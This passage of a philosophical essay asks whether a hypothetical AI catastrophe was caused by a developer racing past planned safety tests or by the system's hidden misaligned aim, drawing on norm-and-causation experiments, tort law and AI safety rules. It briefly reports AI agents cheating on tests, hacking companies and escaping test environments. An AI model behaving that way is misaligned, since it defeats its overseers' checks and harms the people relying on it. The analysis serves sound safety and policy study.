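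The developer's three months of tests were likewise part of a process for catching faults, and this process failed when the managers stopped the tests. On this view, racing involves a malfunction in the company and misalignment involves one in the system, so the standard of proper functioning is not enough on its own to determine which of them caused the catastrophe.

The managers could reply that they had the authority to change the plan, just as an engineer may redesign a machine, whereas Lauren had no authority to cancel the oiling. That reply works only if no rule required the managers to finish the tests.

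## The case for racing as a breach of safety norms

If a rule required the managers to finish the tests, people would have a reason to call racing the cause no matter how many other developers hurry. The managers would have broken that rule, whereas the system had no duties to break. When an outcome needed two conditions and only one of them broke a rule, people tend to call that one the cause, so they would tend to choose racing. This argument needs evidence that people do choose causes this way and a rule that the managers actually broke.

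### Two people who took pens

The evidence starts with a case set in a philosophy department. Professors and administrative assistants both usually take pens from the receptionist's desk, but only the assistants are allowed to. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist has to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

Knobe and Ben Fraser gave this story to participants in an experiment they published in 2008. According to *Cause and Norm*, participants rated their agreement that Professor Smith caused the problem at an average of 5.2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), compared with 2.8 for the assistant. Both took pens, both acts were common, and the problem needed both, so the obvious difference is that Smith broke a rule.

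The 5.2 may be a mistake. Summers quotes the original averages as 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, on a scale from −3 to +3. Adding four converts these to a scale from 1 to 7 and gives 6.2 and 2.8. The original statistics also suggest that only 18 people took part. Neither problem casts much doubt on the effect, because Summers lists several later studies that also found it.

Norms seem to matter even more when the supposed cause is an omission. The developer skipped ten weeks of tests, but the local dentist did not test the system either. Summers cites work by Paul Henne and colleagues, who found that people call an omission a cause if it breaks a norm, but not otherwise. A norm requiring the developer to test its system would explain why people blame its omission and not the dentist's. Without such a norm, people might not count the missing tests as a cause, though the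 release would still be an act rather than an omission.

The pen experiment only partly supports the argument. The professor and the assistant both usually took pens, so frequency could not favour either of them. In the AI scenario, misalignment may be much rarer than racing. A closer match would be a story in which the assistant was allowed to take pens but had never taken one before, while the professor often took them despite the rule. People might still pick the professor, but the original experiment did not test this. It shows that breaking a rule can be enough to make something the cause when neither act is unusual. Later experiments have tested more directly whether rule-breaking outweighs rarity.

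The assistant also did nothing wrong in any sense, whereas a misaligned system has at least malfunctioned. So in the AI scenario, anyone judging the cause has to weigh the breach of safety norms against a malfunction as well as a rare event.

### When a whole trade is careless

Lawyers often deal with rules that people commonly break. Suppose most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, and one of them hits a cyclist whom a driver at the limit would have missed. A court can say that the driver's speed caused the injury, even though that speed was usual for the road.

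Based on cases like this one, Stapleton objects to Hart and Honoré that the law treats even common departures from a required standard as causes. Summers accepts the objection but thinks the pen experiment shows how to repair their theory. Ordinary people also treat common breaches as causes, so a judge who does the same may still be using common sense.

That seems to help the case for racing, but Stapleton herself does not think a breach should settle what counts as the cause. In *Choosing what we mean by "causation" in the law*, she proposes that lawyers use "causation" only for the question of whether a factor was involved in an outcome, and deal with what people ought to have done under other headings.

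In one of her examples, a gardener has a contract to give a plant two litres of water a day but gives it none, and the plant dies. The court uses the contract to decide which omission to ask about. Whether the plant would have lived with two litres a day is then a question of fact.

A rule requiring safety tests would work the same way. It would direct a court to ask what would have happened if the managers had finished the tests, and the court would find that there would have been no catastrophe. But there would also have been no catastrophe without the misalignment. On Stapleton's approach, the rule gives the court a reason to look into the racing, but not to call it *the* cause.

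The best-known ruling on common carelessness is *The T. J. Hooper*, by the appeals judge Learned Hand (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up, and two of the barges sank off the New Jersey coast. Other tugs on the route had received a radio forecast and taken shelter, but these two had no working radios and carried on. Hand had to decide whether the tugs were at fault.

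In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tug owner could say that going without radios was ordinary, because only one company on that coast supplied them to its tugs. Judge Hand, in the opinion as Whitney edited it for economics students, accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but he said that a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a new device. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". If that is right, an AI developer cannot defend a half-tested release by showing that its competitors do the same.

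But Hand did not need to go that far, because he also said that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not. More importantly for causal selection, his remarks about custom concern negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. He treated causation separately, with an ordinary but-for argument that the tugs would have received the forecasts if they had been properly equipped.

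The barges were also faulty. Both of their pumps failed, and Hand thought that one barge would probably, or at least possibly, have stayed afloat if its pump had kept working. So the case involved both a malfunction and a neglected precaution, much like the AI scenario. The trial judge had held the tugs and the barges jointly liable to the owners of the coal, and Hand's court held the tugs liable without releasing the barges from liability. The case therefore supports the view that a careless practice is still careless when it is common, but not the further view that carelessness replaces a malfunction as the cause.

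### The rules that AI developers are under

A rule against racing could forbid skipping the safety work, or it could forbid competing in the first place.

Rules against skipping safety work are much older than AI. In *Mather v. Rillston*, the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1895 that anyone carrying on a very dangerous occupation must use "all appliances readily attainable known to science" to prevent accidents. The words "readily attainable" mean that no one has to use a safety test that hasn't been invented. But in the scenario, the developer had already planned the tests that would have found the hidden aim, so it could easily have used them.

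The Asilomar AI Principles apply a similar idea to AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published them after a conference of researchers in 2017. The fifth principle, "Race Avoidance," reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Despite the title, two developers that compete fiercely but test their systems properly would comply with it.

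In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, but only if that project shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was concerned that the late stages of developing such systems could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

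Developers have since written safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing or delaying new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". OpenAI was less firm when it updated its framework in April 2025, writing that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's rules therefore depend partly on what its rivals do.

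Some of these promises now have legal force. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The law lets each company decide much of what its framework says but requires the company to follow it. The European Union's AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, it has required providers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to assess and reduce serious risks.

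Here is how each of these rules would apply to the managers who stopped a three-month test after two weeks:

| Rule | Force | Would stopping the tests break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle on racing | Voluntary | Yes, if it counts as corner-cutting |
| OpenAI's Charter | A company's public promise | No, unless the rival was a safety-conscious project close to general intelligence |
| Developer's own safety framework | A company's public promise | Only if the framework promised the tests |
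| California's law | Legal, for large developers | Yes, if the published framework promised the tests |
| EU AI Act | Legal, for the most capable general-purpose models | Probably, if two weeks of tests fell short of the state of the art |

The managers might not be the only ones who breached a norm. If the engineers broke a rule about training by being careless, the misalignment would also result from a breach. The argument for racing as the cause is strongest if only the managers breached a norm.

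### Competing and cutting corners

Nearly all of these rules prohibit skipping safeguards, which a developer can do without having any rivals. A company with no competitors that stopped its tests after two weeks to save money would break the same rules as the managers in the scenario. Strictly speaking, then, the argument from rules implies that the cause was the release of a half-tested system. The managers would have finished the tests if they had not been afraid of losing customers to the rival, but no rule prohibited that fear.

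Competition is usually lawful, and antitrust law can stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so it is hard to treat competing as a breach in itself. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) opens by mentioning that AI labs are racing, but the behaviour it calls alarming is that of AI agents that cheat on tests and hack companies. The sponsors treat the race as a background condition that makes protection urgent.

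People inside the industry have asked for a way to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked the U.S. government to support international work on the technical and political "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (MLex 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). If the signatories thought an existing rule required companies to slow down, they would presumably have asked the government to enforce it.

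Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each does better by competing, whatever the others do. A rule against competing would therefore require a company to accept a loss that its rivals might not share. A rule against skipping planned tests can also set a company back, but the company can follow it and still try to win.

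### Vague and weakly enforced rules

Professor Smith plainly broke the rule in the pen story, but AI developers' rules are often less clear. Suppose a framework promises "appropriate testing" before each release. The managers could say that two weeks of tests were appropriate, while their critics could say that three months were needed.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral replied that this way of grading penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. Customers who run Mistral's models can build in whatever safety controls they need. Mistral and its critics therefore disagree about both who has to provide the safeguards and how good they should be,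 and a failing grade from a nonprofit does not show that a company broke a rule.

But vague rules can have clear cases. "Drive carefully" plainly forbids driving with your eyes shut, even though it sets no speed for a bend. The scenario is closer to a clear case than most real ones will be. The developer itself had decided that the system needed three months of tests, and it stopped them because of a rival, not because it had learned that the system was safe. A company that had planned only two weeks of tests from the start would be much harder to accuse of a breach.

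The legal penalties are uneven. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company with billions of dollars at stake might just pay the fine. The EU's fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but under the Act, the European Commission could not fine these providers until August 2026.

Weak enforcement is a good reason to expect more breaches, but not to ignore them when choosing a cause. In the pen study, participants called Smith the cause even though the receptionist could only send emails and professors kept taking the pens.

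A safety law can also matter in an ordinary lawsuit. Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur* gives the usual American rule that someone who breaks a safety law without excuse is negligent if the law was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that type of victim. A court might doubt whether a law about publishing safety frameworks was meant to prevent a particular catastrophe. Even if it was, the rule covers accidents that the person's "conduct causes", so someone suing the developer would still have to prove causation as well as the breach.

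### Companies that can change their own rules

If the professors had written the pen rule themselves and had voted on Sunday evening to let professors take pens, Smith would have broken no rule by taking the pen on Monday, but the receptionist would still have missed the message. AI developers can often change their rules in this way, because they write their own frameworks.

Anthropic changed its framework in February 2026. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a complaint by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause whether or not its rivals did. A release that would have broken the old framework might comply with the new one. California's law does not prevent such changes, but it requires a developer that makes a significant change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

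The malfunction argument had the same weakness, since a company can also rewrite the specification for its system's behavior. The weakness is worse here because competition gives companies a reason to relax testing rules. If a company weakens a rule to keep up with its rivals and then releases a half-tested system, it would be strange to say that racing was not the cause because the company had changed the rule before the release.

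A defender of the argument can appeal to rules that the company did not write. The EU's requirements apply whatever a developer's framework says, and so does the general legal duty to take reasonable care where it covers this kind of harm. Hand's remarks about custom support this reply, because a trade that cannot lower the standard of care by common practice presumably cannot lower it by amending its policies. But these outside rules are vaguer than the company's own promise of three months of tests. The company can withdraw that promise, but it would be easy to apply, whereas people can argue for years about what reasonable care requires.

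### Whether people accept the rules

Rules can also fail to settle the matter because people disagree about them. *Cause and Norm* mentions an experiment in which opponents of abortion and supporters of abortion rights made different causal judgements about acts intended to end the life of a fetus. If moral disagreement affects causal judgement in that way, people who think racing is wrong and people who think it is justified may well choose different causes for the same AI catastrophe.

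People disagree about whether racing is justified. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, said that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". It also accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges while using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees. The signatories include Nobel laureates, AI safety researchers and critics of the technology, which might seem to show broad agreement that racing is wrong.

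The signatories also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. He probably doesn't object to speed, but he can share the others' complaint that Anthropic says one thing and does another. According to the statement, Anthropic's rivals are racing too. The statement may therefore show more agreement about honesty than about racing, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks.

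Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the company's claim to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Anthropic also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its framework, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The comparison with the rest of the industry would not have impressed Hand, because a company with the best safeguards in its industry may still need better ones. The tests and the framework are a better answer, because they bear on whether Anthropic takes enough care and not just on whether it takes more than others.

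Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he describes a common excuse among the leaders of AI companies, that they cannot stop the race but can race more safely than their competitors. Soares says he is not confident about whether this justifies building such a dangerous technology, but he thinks it gives the companies a greater duty to change their situation. If even a severe critic is unsure, a norm against taking part in the race is far from settled.

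Other critics think these companies have the wrong safety norms altogether. *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, from the AI Now Institute, quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who says Anthropic has always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to the harm today's chatbots do. She might agree that skipping a safety test is wrong and still want different tests.

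AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that view among American adults. The poll suggests that many people would welcome a norm against racing, but it doesn't show that they think one already exists. People can think that house prices are rising too fast, for example, without thinking that any seller has broken a rule.

Some politicians want to make AI safety rules mandatory. The U.S. congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" after AI models escaped their test environments. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which was yet law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act,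 would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Under such a rule, a developer that released a model without approval would clearly be in breach, even if many of its rivals had done the same.

The parties to these disputes disagree much less about skipping safeguards. Anthropic defends itself by pointing to its tests, and Mistral says its customers can add controls. Neither says that a developer may release a dangerous system without any safeguards because its rivals are doing so. Developers can still argue about how much testing is enough, but the managers in the scenario would have trouble making that argument, since they abandoned tests they had thought necessary.

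## The view that frequency and rules form one scale of normality

The arguments for misalignment and for racing each rely on one kind of norm, but the theory in *Cause and Norm* implies that hardly anyone judges by only one. According to this theory, people combine the norms they know into one overall sense of how normal something is, and they tend to pick the less normal condition as the cause. If that is right, people's answer about the cause of an AI catastrophe depends on how normal racing and misalignment each seem to them overall, and they don't choose a kind of norm first.

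### How an abnormal event becomes the cause

In an example from Hitchcock and Knobe, a journal rejects a philosophy paper because its reviewer hates the word "and" and thinks nobody should use it more than three times on a page. The paper's authors will immediately think of what would have happened with an ordinary reviewer, but not of what would have happened if the reviewer had written a catchy pop song about their paper. Hitchcock and Knobe say that only the ordinary reviewer is a relevant counterfactual, meaning an alternative to what happened that people treat as worth considering.

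They propose that people place each event on a scale from normal to abnormal. When an event is abnormal, people imagine something more normal in its place, and if the outcome would then have been very different, they call the abnormal event a cause. When an event is normal, people may never imagine an alternative, so they may never notice that the outcome depended on it too. For example, the rejection also depended on the authors' ordinary use of "and", but a paper almost without the word is too strange to come to mind.

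Some of the evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read about a Mr Jones, who died on his way home from work when a teenager on drugs drove a truck through a red light. In one version Jones had left work early, and in another he had taken a scenic route. Participants then completed his family's "if only" thoughts. They mostly changed whatever had been unusual that day, which was the early departure in one version and the scenic route in the other.

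That result concerns frequency. For prescriptive norms, Hitchcock and Knobe cite a study of how people imagine a card game turning out differently. Participants preferred strengthening the losing hand to weakening the winning one. This is weaker evidence, because a strong hand is better than a weak one but no rule requires a player to have it.

In the AI scenario, the theory predicts that people will call racing the cause if they think more readily of the managers finishing the tests, and misalignment if they think more readily of a system without the hidden aim.

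Normality is also partly comparative. Hitchcock and Knobe think that even if professors and assistants both rarely took pens, the assistant's act would still be more normal, and people would be unlikely to imagine it not happening. People could therefore overlook racing as a cause even if it was quite abnormal, as long as misalignment was more abnormal.

### Why people might use one scale

Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people blend frequency and rules because each is a rough guide to the other. We can often predict what people will do by assuming they will do what is best, and we can often assume that an option many people choose is not very bad. People may therefore have developed a single idea of the normal that works fairly well for both predicting behavior and judging options, though it is not ideal for either.

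This shortcut could easily mislead people about racing. A new engineer who sees every developer cut its tests short might conclude that cutting tests isn't very dangerous. But the developers may do this only because they fear one another, in which case the habit is evidence of competitive pressure, not safety.

Knobe himself, writing with Bear in the newspaper article *Caught in the normalisation trap*, says that people usually do not stop to separate the typical from the acceptable, and urges readers to be vigilant about this tendency. So even if the theory correctly describes how people choose causes, those running an inquiry might have good reason to separate the two kinds of norm.

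### Evidence for the blend

Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), tested whether people's idea of the normal combines the average and the ideal. They asked 92 people about 20 topics, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. Some participants guessed the average, others gave the ideal, and the rest said what was normal. For television, the average guess was 4 hours, the ideal was 2.3 and the normal amount was 3. The normal figure fell between the other two for 14 of the 20 topics. The average influenced the normal figure about twice as much as the ideal did.

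People might misremember the amounts they approve of as common. To check, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a stagnar. They showed 302 people 100 stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one hunted. The typical length and the best length varied between participants. Afterwards, some participants adjusted a picture until it looked like a normal stagnar, and others until it looked like an average one. The lengths they chose as "normal" were shifted towards the best length, but those they chose as "average" were not. Participants apparently remembered the average separately from the ideal and combined the two only when they thought about what was normal.

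The same mixture affected which amounts people called large and which examples of a category, such as grandmothers, they found typical. But in the stagnar experiment, the typical and best lengths together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in what people called normal.

The studies also apply only indirectly to racing, because none of them tested judgments about causes and an ideal is different from a rule. If a company thinks a year of testing would be ideal but its rules require only three months, a release after six months falls short of the ideal without breaking any rule.

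The results for individual topics give a more specific reason for caution. People guessed that about 35 per cent of students cheat on an exam, but said that the ideal was under 4 per cent and the normal figure 16 per cent, so their disapproval seems to have lowered the normal figure considerably. For the share of middle-school pupils who are bullied, the average guess was 27.6 per cent, the ideal was 2.3 per cent and the normal figure was 27.3 per cent. Bullying is surely as bad as cheating on an exam, yet disapproval made almost no difference to the figure people gave as normal. If racing is more like bullying in this respect, people could think it wrong once there is a rule against it and still consider it normal.

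### Ranking possible worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock turn the idea that normality guides causal judgement into a formal model. In their model, a possible world is a list of what did and did not happen. Using the letters from the earlier equation, with R for racing, M for misalignment and C for the catastrophe, the AI scenario involves three such worlds:

| World | R | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
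| The managers finish the tests and find the hidden aim | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The managers race, but the system is aligned | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The world with the finished tests is the "witness" for racing because it shows that the catastrophe would not have happened without the racing, and the world with the aligned system is likewise the witness for misalignment. A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world, and the condition with the more normal witness is the better cause.

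Suppose racing is typical of AI developers but misalignment is not typical of their systems. What happened then contains one atypical thing, the misalignment. The world with the aligned system contains none. The world with the finished tests contains two, the misaligned system and a developer that does not race. That world is less normal than what happened, so it does not count as a witness, and racing is not a cause at all, just like the oxygen in an ordinary fire.

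Suppose that a rule makes racing untypical too. Both witnesses are then more normal than what happened, since each removes one untypical thing and leaves the other. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's guideline, neither of two such worlds ranks above the other unless there is a special reason to rank them. They call the worlds "incomparable" rather than equally normal. Similarly, a person might refuse to say whether a rude guest is worse than a broken oven without thinking that the two are equally bad.

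Halpern and Hitchcock allow for incomparable worlds partly because different kinds of normality may be involved. This makes their model more cautious than the theory in *Cause and Norm*, which Hitchcock also co-wrote. If every alternative has a single overall degree of normality, any two can be ranked, even if only as equals. On Halpern and Hitchcock's model, racing and misalignment could both be causes without either being "the cause", and people who feel torn between them need not be confused.

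Someone can still give a special reason for ranking the two worlds, but must defend it. In an earlier paper, *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock say that a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes must be able to justify the model behind the claim. A model that includes normality is harder to justify, because normality can refer to moral obligations, social conventions, typical examples or statistics. A developer's lawyer who treats racing as typical is making a modeling choice that the other side can challenge.

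Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, object that Halpern and Hitchcock stress the difference between statistical and prescriptive norms but then rank both on a single scale. They also think it far too strict to say that a typical event is never a cause. Suppose you throw a ten-sided die and win a car if it lands on six or lower. If it lands higher, you get a hundred more throws and win only if none is a one. You throw a four and win. Your throw was typical, since it had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, but it would be absurd to deny that it caused you to win the car.

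Their own measure keeps the two kinds of norm separate. It gives a probability for how often something happens and, if a norm applies, a second figure for how often it should happen. The second figure then replaces the first in judging causes. When an outcome needed both of two conditions, the causal strength of each is one minus the figure that applies to it.

If developers race in 90 per cent of cases and 10 per cent of their systems are misaligned, then with no norms, racing scores 0.1 and misalignment scores 0.9. If a strict rule forbids racing, racing scores 1 and becomes the stronger cause, however common it is. But under a norm of proper functioning, systems should never be misaligned either. If that norm counts too, misalignment also scores 1, and the two are equally strong causes.

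So keeping the norms separate does not settle the choice, because someone still has to decide which norms count. The measure also ignores frequency once a norm applies, which fits poorly with Bear and Knobe's finding that the average influenced people's idea of the normal even when they had a clear idea of what would be better.

### Scoring racing and misalignment

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, return to a single scale but make it numerical. They assume that people judge a possible cause by imagining different versions of what happened, and imagine normal versions more often. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, explain why rules as well as frequency would affect which versions people imagine. Someone who watches the police deny a suspect a legal right may imagine them respecting it because that is the ideal,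 even if the police almost never do.

Suppose racing has a normality of 0.9 and misalignment has a normality of 0.1. To judge how much racing caused the catastrophe, someone imagines 100 versions of the event. Racing's normality of 0.9 means it appears in 90 of them and is missing from 10.

In the 10 versions without racing, the person keeps the misalignment as it was and checks whether the catastrophe still happens. It never does, so racing passes this test of necessity all 10 times. In the 90 versions with racing, the person lets the misalignment vary and checks whether racing is enough for a catastrophe. The system is misaligned in a tenth of these versions, so racing passes 9 times. Racing passes 19 of the 100 tests, which gives it a causal strength of 0.19.

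The same procedure gives misalignment 0.99. It is missing from 90 versions and passes the test of necessity in all of them. In the other 10, racing is present 9 times, so misalignment passes 9 more. When an outcome needs both conditions, the general formula is

strength = (1 − c) + c × o

where c is the normality of the candidate cause and o is the normality of the other condition. Icard and colleagues did not test whether people really imagine cases in this way, and they point out that the formula could be right even if people do not.

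They did test the surprising prediction that breaking a norm should make something *less* of a cause when either of two conditions would have been enough for the outcome. In that case, a candidate's causal strength equals its own normality. In one of their stories, two people, Billy and Suzy, enter a room with a motion detector at the same time. In some versions the detector goes off only if it detects two people, and in others one person is enough. The versions also vary in whether Billy has permission to be there.

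In an experiment using four stories, 426 participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. When the outcome needed both people, the average rating was 5.6 if Billy broke a rule and 3.4 if he did not. When either person was enough, it was 3.3 if he broke a rule and 4.2 if he did not. The same reversal appeared in a second experiment, with 370 participants, that used unusual events in place of broken rules. These results support the view that frequency and rules form one scale, because both had the same pattern of effects.

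The reversal could matter in a real investigation, because investigators can't predict which cause people will pick until they know whether the catastrophe required both racing and misalignment. Suppose the cancelled tests would have missed the hidden aim anyway, and the rushed release had such poor security that criminals would have used even an aligned system to cause the same catastrophe. Either racing or misalignment would then have been enough, so with the same normalities as before, racing would score 0.9 and misalignment 0.1.

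### Why breaking a rule may not be enough

In the original scenario, the catastrophe needed both racing and misalignment. The table gives the strengths for three pairs of normalities. The figures are made up, and no one has measured the real ones.

| What people think | Normality of racing | Normality of misalignment | Strength of racing | Strength of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is usual and acceptable; misalignment is rare | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
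| Racing breaks an important rule; misalignment is rare | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Racing breaks an important rule; misalignment is to be expected | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.58 |

From the first row to the second, people come to think that racing breaks an important rule. Racing's strength as a cause rises from 0.19 to 0.73, but misalignment is still the stronger cause. In the bottom row, racing is no worse than before, but it becomes the stronger cause because misalignment seems more normal.

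A little algebra shows why. Write r for the normality of racing and m for the normality of misalignment. Then

strength of racing − strength of misalignment = (1 − r + rm) − (1 − m + mr) = m − r

so racing is the stronger cause only if r is smaller than m. Breaking a rule makes racing more of a cause, but it makes racing *the* cause only if racing ends up less normal than misalignment.

This weakens the argument from safety rules because misalignment may be both rare and a malfunction, unlike the assistant's taking a pen. People would reach the bottom row only if they found misalignment so common that it seemed fairly normal despite being a malfunction.

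In the middle row, racing scores 0.73 and misalignment 0.93, so many people might agree that racing caused the catastrophe and also that misalignment did. They would favour misalignment only if they had to choose one as *the* cause.

Misalignment's strength as a cause falls slightly between the top two rows, from 0.99 to 0.93, although nothing about the system has changed. Icard and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found this kind of effect. In one, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than some number. People were less inclined to say he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11 from the dice than when he needed more than 2. Similarly, a campaign that convinced the public that racing was outrageous might make misalignment seem like less of a cause, even if it never mentioned misalignment.

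### When racing makes misalignment more likely

The formula assumes that the two conditions are independent, so that imagining one does not make the other more likely. This holds in the original scenario, where the hidden aim existed before the managers heard about their rival. But if a developer had rushed training as well as testing, racing might have created the fault.

Icard and Knobe give a more general version of the measure that can handle this. To test whether a condition is enough for the outcome, a person imagines adding it from outside and lets its effects follow. Adding racing makes misalignment more likely, but adding misalignment does not make racing more likely, because a system's faults do not affect whether its developer hurried earlier. The formula for misalignment therefore stays the same, but in the formula for racing, o becomes the normality of misalignment *given that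 the developer races*.

Suppose racing has a normality of 0.3. Misalignment has a normality of 0.6 if the developer races and 0.1 if it does not, which gives it 0.25 overall. Racing then scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, and misalignment scores 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.83. Racing is the stronger cause even though it is slightly more normal than misalignment. If the two were independent, with the same overall normality, racing would score only about 0.78 and misalignment would be the stronger cause.

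So the rule that the less normal condition counts as the cause can fail when one condition helps to produce the other. Evidence that hurried training produces more misaligned systems would strengthen the case that racing is the cause, even if it did not make racing seem any worse. But the effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Hurried training makes misalignment more likely but no more acceptable, so it should raise only the part of misalignment's normality that comes from frequency.

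### How much each kind of norm counts

Icard and colleagues do not specify how frequency and rules combine, which is the biggest gap in the theory. They assume only that something seems more normal if it is more common or more in line with the rules.

The gap matters because the answer can depend on the weights. Suppose overall normality is a weighted average of a frequency score and a rules score. For frequency, racing gets 0.9 and misalignment 0.1. For rules, racing gets 0.1 because it is a serious breach, and misalignment gets 0.5 because a malfunction breaks a norm but isn't a moral wrong.

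If frequency and rules count equally, racing has an overall normality of 0.5 and misalignment has 0.3, so people will pick misalignment. If frequency has a fifth of the weight, racing has 0.26 and misalignment has 0.42, so they will pick racing. The answer switches when frequency has a third of the weight. Two people who agree about every fact and rule could therefore name different causes just because one gives rules more weight.

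Bear and Knobe's studies do not supply the missing weights, because the weights changed with the task. The average counted for more than the ideal when people said how much television was normal, but for slightly less when they adjusted the stagnar. The ideal hardly mattered when people judged whether an amount of television or exercise was large. Bear and Knobe also doubt that the normal is a simple weighted average. The amount people called normal fell outside the range between average and ideal for 6 of their 20 topics, and did so again for 3 of those 6 when they repeated the study with more people.

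How normal an action seems may also depend on what the person knows. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, call the knowledge of the people in such stories an "often neglected factor" in research on normality and causes. A manager who races while knowing that many systems have hidden aims may seem to act less normally than one who doesn't know this, even if both break the same rule.

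The theory rules out some answers, whatever the weights. If misalignment is rarer than racing, and people think it at least as serious a departure from how things should be, no weighted average can make racing less normal than misalignment. As long as the conditions are independent, people can select racing as the cause only if they think that the managers' breach was worse than the system's malfunction, or that misalignment is more common than racing.

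## The views that no single cause should be picked or that the choice is blame

The arguments so far assume that it makes sense to pick either racing or misalignment as the cause of the catastrophe. Many philosophers think it doesn't, because both are causes and neither is more of a cause than the other. Several psychologists and philosophers have a different doubt. They think people who pick racing may really be saying who is to blame.

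### Every necessary condition as a cause

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill noticed that people often call one condition the cause and the others mere conditions. He thought they had no philosophical right to do so. *Cause and Norm* quotes him as saying that the real cause "is the whole of these antecedents". Taken literally, this means that the cause of the catastrophe was racing and misalignment together, rather than either one alone, along with everything else the catastrophe needed, such as electricity.

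In 1973, David Lewis counted each condition as a cause in its own right. He knew that people single out causes that are abnormal, under human control, good or bad, or interesting to them, but he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". Ned Hall later called Lewis's sense of "cause" "egalitarian". In that sense, a full list of a forest fire's causes includes the oxygen and the dry wood as well as the lightning, and people leave out the oxygen only because it is less noticeable.

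For Lewis and Hall, racing and misalignment are both causes, and calling one "the cause" is a matter of emphasis. They could accept a public inquiry that concentrates on racing. But the inquiry should give its real reason for doing so, perhaps that a rule about testing is easy to enforce, and not claim that racing was more of a cause than misalignment.

Hitchcock and Knobe reply that an egalitarian concept of causation would be useless. Suppose a student fails a test. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher, if the Earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. Only the drinking is worth her attention, and they think people have a concept of causation because it picks out conditions like that one. The equation C = min(R, M) already implies that removing either racing or misalignment would have prevented the catastrophe, so someone who knew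 this would learn nothing from hearing that both were causes.

McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, answers that people may have a concept for reasons other than its usefulness. They may have it because they learn about causes partly by noticing features of a single event, such as one ball touching another just before the second moves. McDonald also suggests that norms affect which alternatives people compare an event with, but not what causes what. On this view, racing made the difference compared with a fully tested release, and misalignment made the difference compared with the release of an aligned system. Both statements are true whatever norms anyone holds, and the norms only influence which of them people care about.

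That seems right about the scenario, and it lets an egalitarian accept nearly everything Hitchcock and Knobe say about how people choose a cause. The remaining dispute is whether ordinary people use the word "cause" as Lewis did.

### Two drivers at a junction

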